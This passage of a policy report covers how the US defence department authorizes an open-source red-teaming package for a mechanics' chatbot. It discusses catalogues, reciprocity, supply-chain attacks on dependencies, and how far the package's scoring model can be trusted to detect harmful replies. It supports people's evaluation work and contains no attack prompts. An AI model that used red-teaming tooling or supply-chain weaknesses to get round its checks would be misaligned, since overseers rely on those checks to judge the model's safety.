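An official can authorize a system with known gaps by attaching conditions. The Department of Defense's tailoring guide calls for an authorization to operate (ATO) with conditions when a team has skipped steps or lacks adequate evidence, and the team must list the shortfalls in its plan of action. For the red-teaming package, sensible conditions would be to keep every outgoing connection blocked except the one to the chatbot, allow only named testers to read the log, and have the team scan its locked dependencies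 every month.

"Significant" changes to a system restart parts of the process, though Carroll considers "significant" imprecise. The 2022 instruction leaves the details to an online service that requires Department-approved credentials. The table below is a reasonable reading of the instruction and the AI guide, but an official may be stricter.

| Change | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| New version of the package with the same functions | The team scans it, compares it with the old version and updates the file |
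| New dependency | The same, but the official should hear about any dependency that contacts an outside service or needs more access |
| New model under test | The model goes through Assess Only; the official reconsiders the ATO if the risk has changed |
| New scoring model | Assess Only again, plus a fresh comparison with human scoring |
| Reopened internet connection | The official decides, because the main safeguard has gone |
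| Move to another network | The official for that network decides |

A new model under test is probably the easiest change to overlook, because the package itself has not changed. If a colleague borrowed the environment to test a chatbot that holds classified repair manuals, the log would soon contain passages from them, and a level 4 cloud is not allowed to hold classified information.

Continuous authorization is meant to avoid repeated approvals of this kind. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, introduced an early version in 2018. The unit's authorizing official approved its process for building and testing software, so developers could release updates that passed the tests without a new authorization for each one. The Department's general criteria, set in 2024, are continuous monitoring of controls, active cyber defence, and an automated development process with security built in.

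Continuous authorization would suit a red-teaming package with monthly releases. If each release waited three months for review, the team would always be about three releases behind and lack the newest attacks. Instead, an automated process could build each release from source, scan it, test it in a sealed environment and admit it if it passed. The team would still need to keep the three-day delay and the check for the exact source repository, since LiteLLM's malicious October version had a valid signature.

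Continuous authorization speeds up updates but does little for a first authorization to operate (ATO). The Department had not settled continuous authorization criteria for AI systems when it issued the AI guide in July 2025. The chief information officer's public library on the Department of War's website still lists such criteria only for software development in general.

### Attempts to make it faster

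On 24 April 2025 Katherine Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, ordered the creation of the Software Fast-Track initiative. In *Accelerating Secure Software*, she gave two reasons that are in tension. Authorization was too slow for modern software, and the Department could not see where its code came from, a problem that open-source contributions from around the world made especially difficult. She wanted clear security and supply-chain requirements, rigorous verification, secure information sharing, and government-led risk decisions. Her office had 90 days to produce a plan.

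The initiative formally began on 1 June 2025, according to AFCEA's *SWFT Initiative Makes Progress, Collects Information From Industry*. By then the Department had asked companies what they could offer, and the Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary* analyses their 420 responses. Ninety per cent said they would supply a software bill of materials, though only about two thirds of those clearly meant one for their own software. Ninety-six per cent said they would share the results of their risk assessments.

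The companies were less sure how to prove that they had developed software securely. Many did not know whether their own statement would be enough or they would have to pay an outside assessor, and some warned that the cost could drive smaller firms out of defence work. Proving it would be even harder for the red-teaming package's four maintainers. A firm that sells the package as part of a product could supply the paperwork, but a team that downloads it for free would probably have to produce its own.

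GovCIO Media's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* describes the initiative's move from a 90-day sprint to a permanent system across the Department. The chief information officer's library lists only Arrington's memo and the summary of responses, and the summary states that it does not determine the plan. A team with a package to authorize will therefore not find a Fast-Track procedure in the library.

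The Department of War (2025) then announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct on 24 September. It has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and ten principles, including automation, continuous monitoring and a focus on the most critical controls. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* seems premature in reporting that it replaces the Risk Management Framework. The official chart, the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, assigns every step of the old framework to one of the new phases, and the library still lists the 2022 instruction. A team should expect to produce the same basic documents, with more of the evidence coming from automated tools.

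The construct gives a larger role to cybersecurity service providers, the organisations that monitor the Department's networks. A provider reviews a system before it joins the network and can admit it in isolation if the provider still has doubts. A watch officer can later disconnect a system that poses a high risk. The chatbot team should warn the provider before each test, because 1,000 hostile prompts in an afternoon would look like an attack.

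Some of the rules for this are now in place. Edwards (2026) reports in *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements* that a July memo set minimum standards for cybersecurity service providers, including a 72-hour limit for triaging incidents. But in August Carroll judged it too early to assess the construct's effect. She expects the construct to help most with cloud applications that fit existing platforms, and less with commercial software not designed for government rules.

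The Army's Project Gatekeeper is the most concrete of the three efforts. Since 23 October 2026, commercial developers have been able to submit code to an isolated environment, which scans it for flaws, checks it against security requirements and suggests fixes. It also produces standard documents for the officials who make ATO decisions. The Army told MeriTalk that evaluation can now take minutes, whereas some vendors had previously waited six to eight months or longer.

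At launch, only vendors with a Department identity card could use Gatekeeper, though the Army planned to open it to the public soon. The package's maintainers are unlikely to have such a card. A scan of the submitted code would also probably not reveal that the virus scanner on another network had deleted 60 attack prompts, because that fault appears only where the package runs.

Congress has addressed delay more directly. Section 1521 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires timelines for authorization across the Department, a way to appeal when approvals stall, written reasons for delays and reports to Congress twice a year. Carroll considers it the only reform so far that changes officials' incentives, because an official otherwise risks blame for a breach but not for a delay. In a July 2026 memo reported by MeriTalk, the Army secretary also ordered the service's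 cybersecurity organisations to adopt continuous authorization.

### Claimed and measured times

It is hard to tell whether any of this has worked. Carroll searched public and internal government records for baseline figures on authorization times and found none, and the figures in circulation measure different things.

| Time | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, down from six to eight months or more | The Army, on Project Gatekeeper | Security evaluation of submitted code |
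| 12 to 18 months | War on the Rocks, a defence publication | What a single authorization can take |
| Up to 36 months | A cybersecurity firm's internal survey, which Carroll cites | 20 projects across several federal organisations |
| One day, or 90 days | Supporters of reform, whom Carroll cites | Programs that already have automated processes and a relationship with an official |

The people involved also measure how long authorization takes from different starting points. Program managers count from when the contract is awarded, officials from when they receive a complete package, and contractors from when they get clear requirements. Their reports could differ by a year even if all of them are honest.

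Carroll's interviews and other sources suggest that teams seeking a first authorization lose much of their time early on, while they look for an official with the right authority and the capacity to take on another system, wait for access to internal websites, and try to find out which controls that official cares about. In the firm's survey, more than half of the projects lost time to problems with credentials or access.

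To apply this to the Army's claim, suppose a first authorization takes 15 months: five to find an official and learn the requirements, seven to evaluate the software and three to wait for a decision. If Gatekeeper cut the evaluation to minutes, the total would fall to eight months, which would be a very good result but still a long wait.

### The dispute over speed

One argument for faster authorization is that delay causes harm. Hegseth said in 2026 that the Department now treats barriers such as authority to operate as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had caused civilian deaths while fixes for known problems awaited authorization. This is one person's belief about one case, and Carroll gives too little detail to judge whether the fixes would have saved anyone.

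Delay can also make systems less secure. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that long authorizations make it harder for the company to bring its more secure designs to government clouds. The same could easily happen with assurance tools. A unit waiting for a tool to be authorized either tests its chatbot with an older tool or does not test it, and the chatbot's weaknesses remain.

There is less evidence that delay drives people to use unapproved tools. Carroll describes programs that look for the official who demands the least paperwork, which weakens the check but doesn't avoid it. She also imagines a manager who releases an update and asks for forgiveness later. Some testers plausibly do the same with a free package that installs in a minute, but Carroll does not count them, and they would have good reason not to report it.

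Some of the delay comes from checks that add very little security and could be dropped. Carroll reports that assessors have asked for documents about physical hardware from teams whose systems run in the cloud, and that officials who oversee hundreds of systems may take familiar-looking paperwork as a sign of a careful program.

The opposing case is that the Department is removing checks faster than it can build better ones. According to War on the Rocks, the Department's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the call to deploy new models within a month. It made assurance one of its four pillars but assigned no office or money to it.

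Meanwhile the Department has fewer people to do the testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Department's independent testing office, by roughly half. That office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. CDAO's responsible AI staff began work on clearer testing processes in spring 2026 and then lost people to a resignation programme and a return-to-office order. On 1 May the Department increased the number of AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, so there is more to test.

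War on the Rocks cites the example of Maven, the Department's AI targeting system, which correctly identified objects 60 per cent of the time in a 2024 evaluation, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. According to War on the Rocks, there appears to be no newer public figure. The result is a good reason to want independent tests, but the evaluation came before the strategy, so it is not evidence against the waivers.

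The two camps agree more than they seem to. War on the Rocks calls the removal of many barriers long overdue. Carroll wants much faster authorization, but she rejects an earlier proposal by the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Department, to skip compliance work before authorization. She objects that no fine on a contractor can undo the leak of sensitive data. The two camps disagree mostly about how much the Department can safely remove before it has rebuilt its capacity to test.

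The law only partly limits what the board can waive. Federal law requires agencies to run a security programme and allows only government officials to accept risk, so the board presumably cannot abolish authorization. But the seven steps and much of the detailed testing come from Department instructions, so on a plain reading the board could, for instance, waive fuzz testing for the red-teaming package. That might save a few days, and the package would still record garbled but dangerous answers as failed attacks.

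Cutting the months that a team spends looking for an official would not remove any checks, so if Carroll is right about where first authorizations lose time, the Department could speed them up considerably without waiving any technical tests. Her first recommendation, to publish which official covers which kind of system and which controls matter most, would also cost little. However, her timeline rests on practitioners' accounts, so the Department should measure the delays before relying on it.

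The harm from a delay in approving an assurance tool depends heavily on whether the AI system is kept out of service until the tool is approved. If the chatbot stays out of service until the red-teaming package is approved, a slow review somewhat inconveniences the mechanics. If the chatbot goes live after 30 days regardless, every further month of review is a month in which people rely on a system that nobody has red-teamed, so a strict review of the tool makes the overall result less safe.

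Anyone who must test new models under the 30-day rule therefore needs an authorized test environment that already contains the red-teaming package before the next model arrives. The new model still has to go through Assess Only, but that is much more likely than a first ATO to be finished within 30 days.

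## Approved catalogues and reuse of another office's approval

If another office has already reviewed the red-teaming package, the chatbot team may be able to skip much of the work. Several official catalogues record such reviews, but CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit list does not. How much work a catalogue saves depends on what its owner checked, which is often less than its users assume.

### Lists with an approval behind them

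| List | What its owner checks | Who may rely on it | What a team still has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-software list of a service or site | Whatever that service or site requires | Users of its systems | Whether the entry covers this version and this use |
| Evaluated-product list | The security functions of one product version | Programs buying security products, mainly for national security systems | Whether the product suits the system, and how to configure it |
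| Iron Bank | How a container was built, and its known flaws | Any Department team | The flaws that remain, the settings and the ATO |
| Provisional cloud authorization | A cloud service, against DISA's rules for an impact level | Any Department component | The security of the team's own application, and the ATO |
| Enterprise Digital Arsenal | The security of development platforms and services | Any Department component | Whether a given package is suitable and safe |

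Site lists of approved software cause the most confusion, because some systems accept only listed software and others have no such rule. Wheeler (2008), a software specialist giving his own view, wrote in *Questions and Answers for 2008 "Open Source Software and DoD" Webinar, 2008* that whether an open-source program has to be on the approved list for defence intelligence systems depends on the system, and almost never on whether the program is open source. A team should find out what a paid product would have to go through and do the same. If the system requires a listing, the team applies for one. This is consistent with the official position in the Department of Defense's 2022 memo, signed by Sherman, that open-source software must meet the same supply-chain and testing standards as any other product.

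The scope of a catalogue entry can be unclear. Wheeler points out that DISA's security guide for Unix also covered the Linux kernel, so a user searching for "Linux" could have missed it. Reading an entry too broadly is more dangerous than overlooking one. A site list may include Python, for example, but it would be a stretch to read that entry as covering every package a user can install with Python.

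Evaluated-product lists cover security products, such as firewalls. A laboratory tests one version of each product against published requirements for that type of product. The National Security Agency has long overseen this work in the United States, and the September instruction assigns it to define technical standards for security tests of software meant for national security systems. A laboratory could usefully test how the red-teaming package protects its log, but a pass would not show whether the scoring model recognises a harmful answer.

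An older DISA list shows how narrow an approval can be. In 2016, according to an archived page from the Unified Capabilities Connection Office, the Department could buy only products then on its Approved Products List. A listed product still needed separate approval before anyone connected it to the Department's telephone network. The Department could no longer buy a product that had dropped off the list, but the product could still get approval to connect. A buyer today would need to check what has replaced these rules.

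Iron Bank is the Air Force's repository of hardened container images, which have had unneeded parts removed and their settings tightened. A contributor submits build instructions, and an automated system builds the image and scans it. The contributor then has to fix or justify each finding before reviewers accept the image. An accepted image can therefore contain known flaws, and the justifications are worth reading. If a justification assumes that the container will have no outside connection, the chatbot team has to make sure it has none.

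A team can also easily assume that Iron Bank's approval covers more than it does. If the team installs the red-teaming package inside an accepted Python image, Iron Bank has reviewed the original image but not the package or its dependencies.

If the start-up behind the package sells it as an online service, the service would need an authorization from FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks cloud services, at a level appropriate to the information. It would also have to meet DISA's cloud requirements, and an authorizing official would still have to issue an ATO. Under the Department of War's instruction, the contract should also cover incident reporting, the government's rights in its data, and the return and destruction of that data when the contract ends. These requirements don't apply to a free copy that the team runs itself.

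The September instruction confirms that provisional cloud authorizations and the Enterprise Digital Arsenal are current in 2026. It does not mention Iron Bank, though it lists "container image and artifact repositories" among the Arsenal's expected contents. It also names no AI assurance tool. A team told that its package is "in the catalogue" should look up the exact name and version before relying on it.

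### The Enterprise Digital Arsenal

Paragraph 3.4 of the Department of War's instruction sets up the Arsenal as a "federated, curated catalog". The military departments and DISA supply its contents and manage it with a senior steering group on software modernization. The catalogue covers development platforms, automated build pipelines, cloud and on-site services, reference designs and reusable software components. Department components must contribute to it and use it.

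The Department's definition describes the platforms and the cloud and on-site services as "authorized", but does not apply that word to the reusable components, such as test tools. Similarly, the security baseline in paragraph 3.5.e requires a software factory, meaning a team with its tools and processes for delivering software continuously, to be hardened, monitored and authorized to at least a moderate standard of confidentiality and integrity. These measures protect a package stored in the factory from tampering after it arrives, but do not make it safe if it was already malicious.

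The Arsenal could still be very useful to testers. It is meant to make software portable across classification levels, including to disconnected networks, where testers now have to carry in the package and every dependency by hand. It is also meant to produce evidence that a machine can check, such as inventories, build records and test results. An official at another office could then confirm that the evidence belongs to the exact file in question, which is hard to do with an emailed scan of a report.

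### The Navy's one required platform

The Navy went further than offering a catalogue in June 2026, when it made Orion, a platform for building and testing software, a mandatory service. Smith (2026), in *Navy Designates Orion DevSecOps Platform, C-SCRM Capability as Enterprise IT Services*, reports that Orion is now the only environment the Navy authorizes for toolsets that include GitLab or Atlassian products, which developers use to store code and track work. The mandate covers software built at impact level 5 and below. Organisations working at level 6 or above only have to name a contact for planning a later move, and tools for building software with little or no code are exempt.

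The Navy surveyed its software factories, chose Orion provisionally in May 2025 and then evaluated it for about a year against the benchmarks for an enterprise service. This was a serious check of the platform, but it did not cover what people later build on it.

Suppose the chatbot belongs to the Navy. The mandate covers the team's connector, build scripts and configuration files, so if the team keeps them in GitLab, it has to use Orion. Orion's status does not authorize running the finished package against the chatbot. The program manager still has to judge the package suitable, and an authorizing official still has to accept the risk of the test environment.

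A second June memo made the Navy's supply-chain risk service mandatory too. Users can look up existing supplier risk profiles in a shared library, so programs should not each have to research the same company. The library will probably help more with assessing the start-up than with assessing the two maintainers who do not work for it.

The Navy also directed all its users to move to GenAI.mil for generative AI in a memo of 28 January 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI*. It is debatable whether a small scoring model inside a test package counts as a generative AI platform. A Navy team should ask before it builds a test around such a model, because changing the model later would mean repeating the comparison with human scoring.

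Using one platform brings savings because the Navy can secure it once and every team can inherit the result. But a fault in Orion affects every team, and a team whose test needs something Orion lacks cannot use the same tools elsewhere. The September instruction has a heading on "mandated use", but it also says platforms should attract users through their value and that the services should not let efficiency "overly constrain" the choice of the best technical solution. Orion will be a good test of whether a service can mandate a platform and still meet those other aims.

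### Using another office's evidence

Reciprocity means one office accepts another's assessment evidence or authorization instead of repeating the work. Suppose a second office wants to red-team a chatbot about ship repairs and asks the first team for its file. The inventory, code analysis and fuzz-test results describe the package, so they remain valid if the second office uses the same version. The log permissions and blocked connections are specific to the first team's cloud, so the second office has to check its own. The comparison with human scoring is only partly reusable, because the scoring model is the same but the new chatbot's harmful answers may be harder to recognise.

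The first team can also hand over code. The instruction requires components to share the custom code they develop, with some exceptions for classified, national security and intelligence work. Code with a military application stays inside the Department, where other teams can find it, reuse it and suggest changes. The second office might therefore start with a working connector and a report that already counts unreadable replies separately.

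Authorizing officials have several reasons to turn down such a file, some better than others. They answer personally for a breach but gain little from avoiding repeated work. Offices also disagree about how risky open-source software is. When GAO reviewed the Department's open-source pilot programme, officials from three components said that security concerns could make the use of open-source software sporadic, while eight officials thought the risks were manageable. A cautious official may not trust a less cautious colleague's conclusion even if both have read the same scan. A better reason is that the file is out of date or describes a different version. The best is that the receiving system holds more sensitive information, so the same flaw would do more harm.

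Paragraph 3.4.d of the instruction addresses the weaker reasons. Software platforms and factories must share machine-readable evidence, and authorizing officials "will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity, avoiding redundant assessments". Because "will" makes this an order, an official who reruns the same code analysis on the same version merely to have it done in-house now seems to be in breach.

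It is less clear whether the official must also accept the other office's decision. The text better fits a narrow reading, in which the official must accept the test results but still decides whether the risk is acceptable, than a broad one, in which good evidence obliges the official to let the software run. The same paragraph requires the evidence to identify the remaining risks to inform adoption, which would have little point if the official had no decision to make.

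The rule has other limits. It covers evidence from platforms and factories, so a file that one program office put together by itself may not qualify. The evidence must be in the standard form that the chief information officer defines, and must be "sufficient to support continuous authorization", which is open to dispute. The paragraph sets no deadline or penalty. A team facing a refusal might do better to use the rule together with the appeals process that Congress ordered in the 2026 defence authorization act.

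For an AI assurance tool, the biggest gap in the reciprocity rule is in the kinds of evidence it covers. Its examples are inventories, build records, security scans and data on how well the software is running. Another paragraph adds a record of the AI models used in testing, so the package should include the scoring model's name and version. But nothing in the list requires anyone to disclose that the model missed one harmful answer in ten, so an official could comply fully with the rule and never learn about it. The first team should still add its comparison with human scoring to the file.

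### The universal list that nobody built

The idea of settling approval with a single list is more than 20 years old. In the early 2000s some people in the Department wanted to ban open-source software, and DISA commissioned a study of how much the Department used. MITRE's *Use of Free and Open-Source Software in the U.S. Department of Defense* (2003) reports a two-week email survey that found 115 programs and 251 examples of their use. Its main conclusion was that open-source software played a more critical role in the Department than people generally recognised. MITRE expected a ban to do serious damage, particularly to network security.

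MITRE also found that most of the Department had neither approved nor rejected open-source software, a condition it called "limbo status". Developers who knew of a good program kept quiet about it because they feared a supervisor would say it was unapproved. Some administrators avoided Apache, a mature and reliable web server, only because they were unsure whether they were allowed to use it.

As a remedy, MITRE proposed a "Generally Recognized As Safe" list to give quick official recognition to programs with commercial support, wide use and a proven record of security and reliability. One suggested measure was how fast a project fixed reported flaws compared with its closed-source rivals. The 115 programs from the survey would be the first candidates, along with others such as Python.

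MITRE recognised that the main weakness of selective approval was that it would probably overlook small but important programs, including some security tools. It therefore also described a mixed approach, with lists of pre-approved products for each area of work and general criteria that would let a team choose other products.

The Department never developed the list, as it acknowledges in its FAQ on open-source software. Instead, a May 2003 memo held open-source software to the same security and licensing requirements as commercial software, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Pentagon Open Source Good to Go* (2008). Uncertainty remained, and by 2008 Daniel Risacher, of the defence secretary's office, was drafting a clearer memo that he hoped to release by early November. It appeared in 2009, and in it Wennergren conceded that misconceptions had been holding back the use of open-source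 software.

*Generally Recognized as Mature (GRAM) OSS/FS programs* (Wheeler, 2004) is a list that Wheeler compiled as a stopgap, because he knew of no organisation that maintained one. He treated maturity as the real issue and warned that a listed program might not be the best one for a given job. He judged the programs informally and hoped that a small team of experts might one day record evidence for each. He left out most libraries, the packages that other programs build on, because there were too many to pick out the important ones. In a red-teaming package with 80 dependencies, most of the unread code is in the libraries.

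MITRE's criteria would give odd results today. The red-teaming package would probably fail because it has four maintainers and a short record. LiteLLM would probably have passed at the start of 2026 because a company backed it and it was very widely used, but passing would not have prevented either of that year's attacks.

### Would one list of AI safety tools work?

A single approved list of AI safety tools would apply MITRE's proposal to a new field. The best argument for it is that it would avoid repeated work. Suppose 30 programs want the same package, and each review takes 60 hours, with 40 spent on the package and 20 on the program's own setting. Separate reviews would take 1,800 hours. If one office reviewed the package for everyone, the total would be 640 hours. These numbers are invented, but the saving is large whenever most of the work concerns the package itself.

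A list would also remove uncertainty about whether a package is allowed, so a tester who finds a package on it can use it openly and spend the time on testing. A list matters more for AI tools than it did for web servers, because many testers lack the expertise to judge AI tools themselves.

Against this, an entry goes stale quickly. If each of the trimmed package's 55 dependencies has a 2 per cent chance of a newly announced flaw in any month, the chance that at least one has a flaw within a month is

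1 − 0.98⁵⁵ ≈ 0.67

so an entry that was accurate on the first of the month would more likely than not need another look by the end of it. Most of those flaws would turn out to be harmless in this package, but somebody would have to find that out.

Approval also needs to specify settings, because the package had a different problem with each scoring model. It would have leaked controlled information with the original model, and it undercounted harmful replies with the smaller one. Listing the package only as "approved" would cover both versions and mislead readers about both. It would also give readers more false reassurance than CDAO's list, because they would have good reason to think somebody had tested the package.

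A shared list may also lead programs to run similar tests. MITRE recommended a variety of products partly because an attacker who finds a flaw in a very widely used one can exploit it everywhere. Similarly, if every program uses the same 1,000 attack prompts, they will all miss the same failures, and companies will have more reason to train their models against those prompts.

Much of this would be less serious if each entry covered one version, one configuration and one use. The chatbot team's entry might look like this:

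| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software | One version of the package, with hashes for it and its 55 dependencies |
| Configuration | Local scoring model, also by version and hash; usage statistics off; fixed copy of the prompts; connections to the chatbot only |
| Approved use | Finding faults in an English-language repair chatbot at impact level 4 |
| Not approved for | Estimating how rare faults are, unless people check a sample of the replies |
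| Known limits | Scoring model missed about one harmful answer in ten; nobody has read the dependencies |
| Responsible office and expiry | The office that did the review; 90 days, or sooner if a serious flaw appears |

Much of the catalogue's protection comes from the hashes. Both LiteLLM attacks in 2026 relied on people installing a new release, so anyone who stayed with a listed copy from before the attack would have been safe. A list of names would have given no protection. However, hashes don't help if the approved release was itself malicious. The malicious releases of XZ Utils were public for about five weeks, long enough for a reviewer to have approved one and recorded its hash.

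Narrow entries also answer most of the objection about settings, and they make false comfort less likely because the limits appear beside the approval. They cannot ensure that the second office's scoring results are accurate, because no reviewer has seen that office's chatbot, and they cannot replace the ATO. Even a perfect entry would help only with the suitability determination and the security review.

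Keeping a catalogue this precise takes a lot of work. A hundred tools, each with four versions a year, three configurations and two uses, would need 2,400 entries a year. At half a day each, they would take 1,200 days, or about six full-time jobs, and half a day is far too little for a proper review. The Navy took about a year to evaluate Orion alone.

The obvious way to avoid this problem is to record only the reviews that offices are already doing. The chatbot team, for example, has done the work for its entry and could publish it in perhaps an hour. The Arsenal would suit these records because the instruction already requires platforms to share evidence there. Several offices could post reviews of the same tool, even if they disagreed. CDAO could set a common format and a minimum sample for human checks, which would be a much better use of three people than reviewing a hundred packages.

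Such a collection would have gaps, especially for new tools, so teams should also be able to use tools it doesn't list. MITRE's mixed approach let teams choose an unlisted program if it met the general criteria, and the suitability factors in the September instruction could serve as those criteria now. If officials began to refuse any unlisted tool, a tester with a new method of attack would be in much the same position as the developers in 2003 who were afraid to tell a supervisor which programs they found useful.

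## Whether the tool's results can be trusted as evidence

An authorizing official can be right to authorize the red-teaming package even if its figures are wrong. In the test of the mechanics' chatbot, the authorized package leaked nothing, but it reported an attack success rate of 4 per cent when the true rate was about 14 per cent. Authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, so someone else has to decide whether to rely on the figure.

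The scoring model missed roughly seven in ten harmful replies. It caught at most 40 and passed about 96 as safe. Those 96 were about one in ten of the 960 replies it passed, which is easy to mistake for the share of harmful replies it missed. A team that sends its file to another office should report the seven in ten, because the one in ten understates how badly the model did.

### Accreditation for an intended use

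The armed forces have long had a similar problem with simulations, because a simulated missile test is useful as evidence only if the simulated missile flies like the real one. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (DoD Instruction 5000.61, 2024) sets out how to judge whether a model or simulation is good enough to support a decision.

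Verification means checking that the model matches its developer's description and specifications. For the red-teaming package, a verifier would check that it sends all 1,000 prompts, records every reply and does the arithmetic correctly. The first of these checks would have caught the missing file of 60 prompts, which a virus scanner had deleted.

Validation means finding out how accurately the model represents the real world for a specific intended use. The package's validator would check whether the attacks resemble what real users and intruders would try, and whether the scoring model agrees with an experienced mechanic about which replies are dangerous.

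Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose. The accreditation authority must make and sign that decision.

The intended use has to specify the class of problem, how the user will apply the model, and what kind of output the model will produce. For example, "testing the chatbot" is too vague, but "finding individual dangerous replies for engineers to fix before release, using 1,000 fixed prompts" is detailed enough. Estimating how often attacks succeed, to help decide whether to field the chatbot, is a different use and needs its own accreditation.

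The record must identify the version, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, the data sources, the known limitations and the person who decided. The Department also wants the effort kept in proportion to the risk of relying on the results, so a team that uses the package for a week of fault-finding could reasonably record all this in a few pages.

### Whether the instruction covers AI assurance tools

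The instruction applies to models, simulations and their associated data, and does not mention software test tools. On a plain reading, it does not cover the package's ordinary Python code.

It is less clear whether the scoring model counts as a model under the instruction, which defines a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process. The scoring model fits this definition fairly well because it mathematically imitates a human reader's judgement. GAO also uses this definition when it describes the Department's AI.

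The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, from the Department of Defense's developmental testing office (February 2025), also treats machine-learning models in defence processes, and the data behind them, as subject to the instruction. This is a little awkward, because the guidebook earlier warns testers that "model" means something different in machine learning than in simulation. At the time of writing, the Department had published no procedures for accrediting the models or the data. A program manager who wants to accredit a scoring model will therefore probably have to devise the method.

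The attack prompts might count as associated data. If they do, a team that presents them as a simulation of what a particular foreign army's hackers would do needs, on a strict reading, the Defense Intelligence Agency's agreement, because the agency is the final validation authority for representations of non-US forces. This requirement was probably not written with chatbots in mind.

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a separate manual for operational testing, and it too covers models and simulations. The rule that comes closest to covering the whole package lets operational testers use automated test output only if somebody has validated it. That rule would apply to the 4 per cent figure if the team offered it in an operational test, but not if the team put it on a slide for the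 program manager.

### How safety engineers qualify their tools

Engineers who build aircraft software answer this more directly, with tool qualification. The aviation standards body RTCA published a standard for it in 2011, DO-330, which has five qualification levels. A tool that writes code for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft gets the strictest level, because a fault in the tool could put an error into the software. A tool that only checks software can at worst miss an error, so it normally gets the lowest level. It moves up one level if engineers use its results to justify skipping other checks and the software is critical enough.

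At the lowest level, engineers write down what they need the tool to do, then show by testing that it does this in the setting where they will use it. They do not need records of how its developers built it, which would suit open-source packages because their maintainers rarely have such records.

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts tools in a similar way. It puts text editors in the lowest class, test tools in the middle and compilers in the highest. Engineers must assess how much they rely on a test tool and how it could fail, and then guard against those failures.

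The red-teaming package is a checking tool under both standards. The most useful lesson for the chatbot team is that a tool needs more scrutiny when people drop other checks because of it. A mediocre scoring model does limited damage if mechanics also spend a week trying to break the chatbot by hand. But if the manager cancels that week because the package reported only 4 per cent, the scoring model could let a dangerous chatbot reach the workshop.

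Neither standard fits perfectly, because both work best for tools whose outputs have a definite right answer. Nobody can completely specify what makes a reply harmful, so a team would have to qualify a scoring model by measuring its error rates and deciding which are acceptable.

No US rule seems to require qualification under either standard for AI assurance tools in general. The Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-330 for civil aircraft software, and the standard could apply to a test tool for an AI component in that software as it would to any other tool. A military contract could also require qualification. The chatbot team is under no such requirement, but it could use the method for free.

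### When the scorer doubles the failure rate

Suppose the second office, with the ship-repair chatbot, uses the package with a different scoring model. The office sends 1,000 attack prompts, and 40 succeed. The scoring model catches 80 per cent of the successes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the failed attacks as successes.

| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 32 | 8 | 40 |
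| Attack failed | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The package reports 80 successes, a rate of 8 per cent, but the true rate is 4 per cent. Only 32 of the 80 are real, and the scoring model missed another 8 real successes. These errors make the chatbot look more dangerous than it is, the opposite of what happened with the first office's scoring model.

Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, here 32 out of 80, or 40 per cent. Recall is the share of harmful replies that the scorer flags, here 80 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all replies that it labels correctly, here 94.4 per cent, but a scorer that labelled every reply safe would be 96 per cent accurate without finding any harmful ones. The Department of Defense's guidebook makes the same point with a system that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

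The error does not shrink as the chatbot improves. Suppose engineers fix most of the faults and only 10 attacks now succeed. The scoring model catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 failed attacks, so the package reports a success rate of nearly 6 per cent. A manager could easily conclude that the repairs had mostly failed, because the reported rate has fallen by little more than a quarter while the true rate has fallen by three quarters.

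If the office knows the scoring model's error rates, it can correct the reported figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04, or 4 per cent, which is right. But when successes are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. If the office believed the false-alarm rate was 3 per cent, it would get 6.5 per cent, and if it believed 7 per cent, it would get 1.4 per cent. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within two percentage points either way, it would have to check about 450 failed attacks by hand.

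The time is better spent on the actual test. A mechanic first reads all 80 flagged replies and finds that 48 are harmless, which removes most of the error. The mechanic then reads a random 100 of the 920 replies that the scoring model passed. If 8 of the 920 are harmful, there is about a 40 per cent chance that none of them appears in the sample. If none does, the office can be fairly confident that no more than about 25 of the 920 are harmful. The true rate would then be between 3.2 and 5.7 per cent, which excludes the reported 8 per cent.

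Reading 300 of the passed replies would give the mechanic a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one miss. At two minutes a reply, the whole check would take about 13 hours. People also make mistakes and disagree about borderline replies, so a second mechanic should read some of the same replies.

This scoring model might deserve accreditation for one use and not for another.

| Intended use | Errors that matter most | A reasonable decision |
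|---|---|---|
| Finding faults to fix | Missed successes | Accept, with a person reading every flagged reply |
| Estimating the success rate | Misses and false alarms | Accept only with a hand-checked sample from both piles |
| Comparing two companies' chatbots | Errors that are more common with one chatbot than with the other | Accept only after checking the scorer on each chatbot's replies |

Comparisons between chatbots can be misleading even when the scoring model is fairly good. Suppose another company's chatbot also gives in to 40 attacks, but the scoring model wrongly counts only 2 per cent of the failed attacks as successes, perhaps because this chatbot refuses in plainer language. The package would report about 5 per cent for this chatbot and 8 per cent for the first, although they are equally safe.

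### How often real tools are wrong

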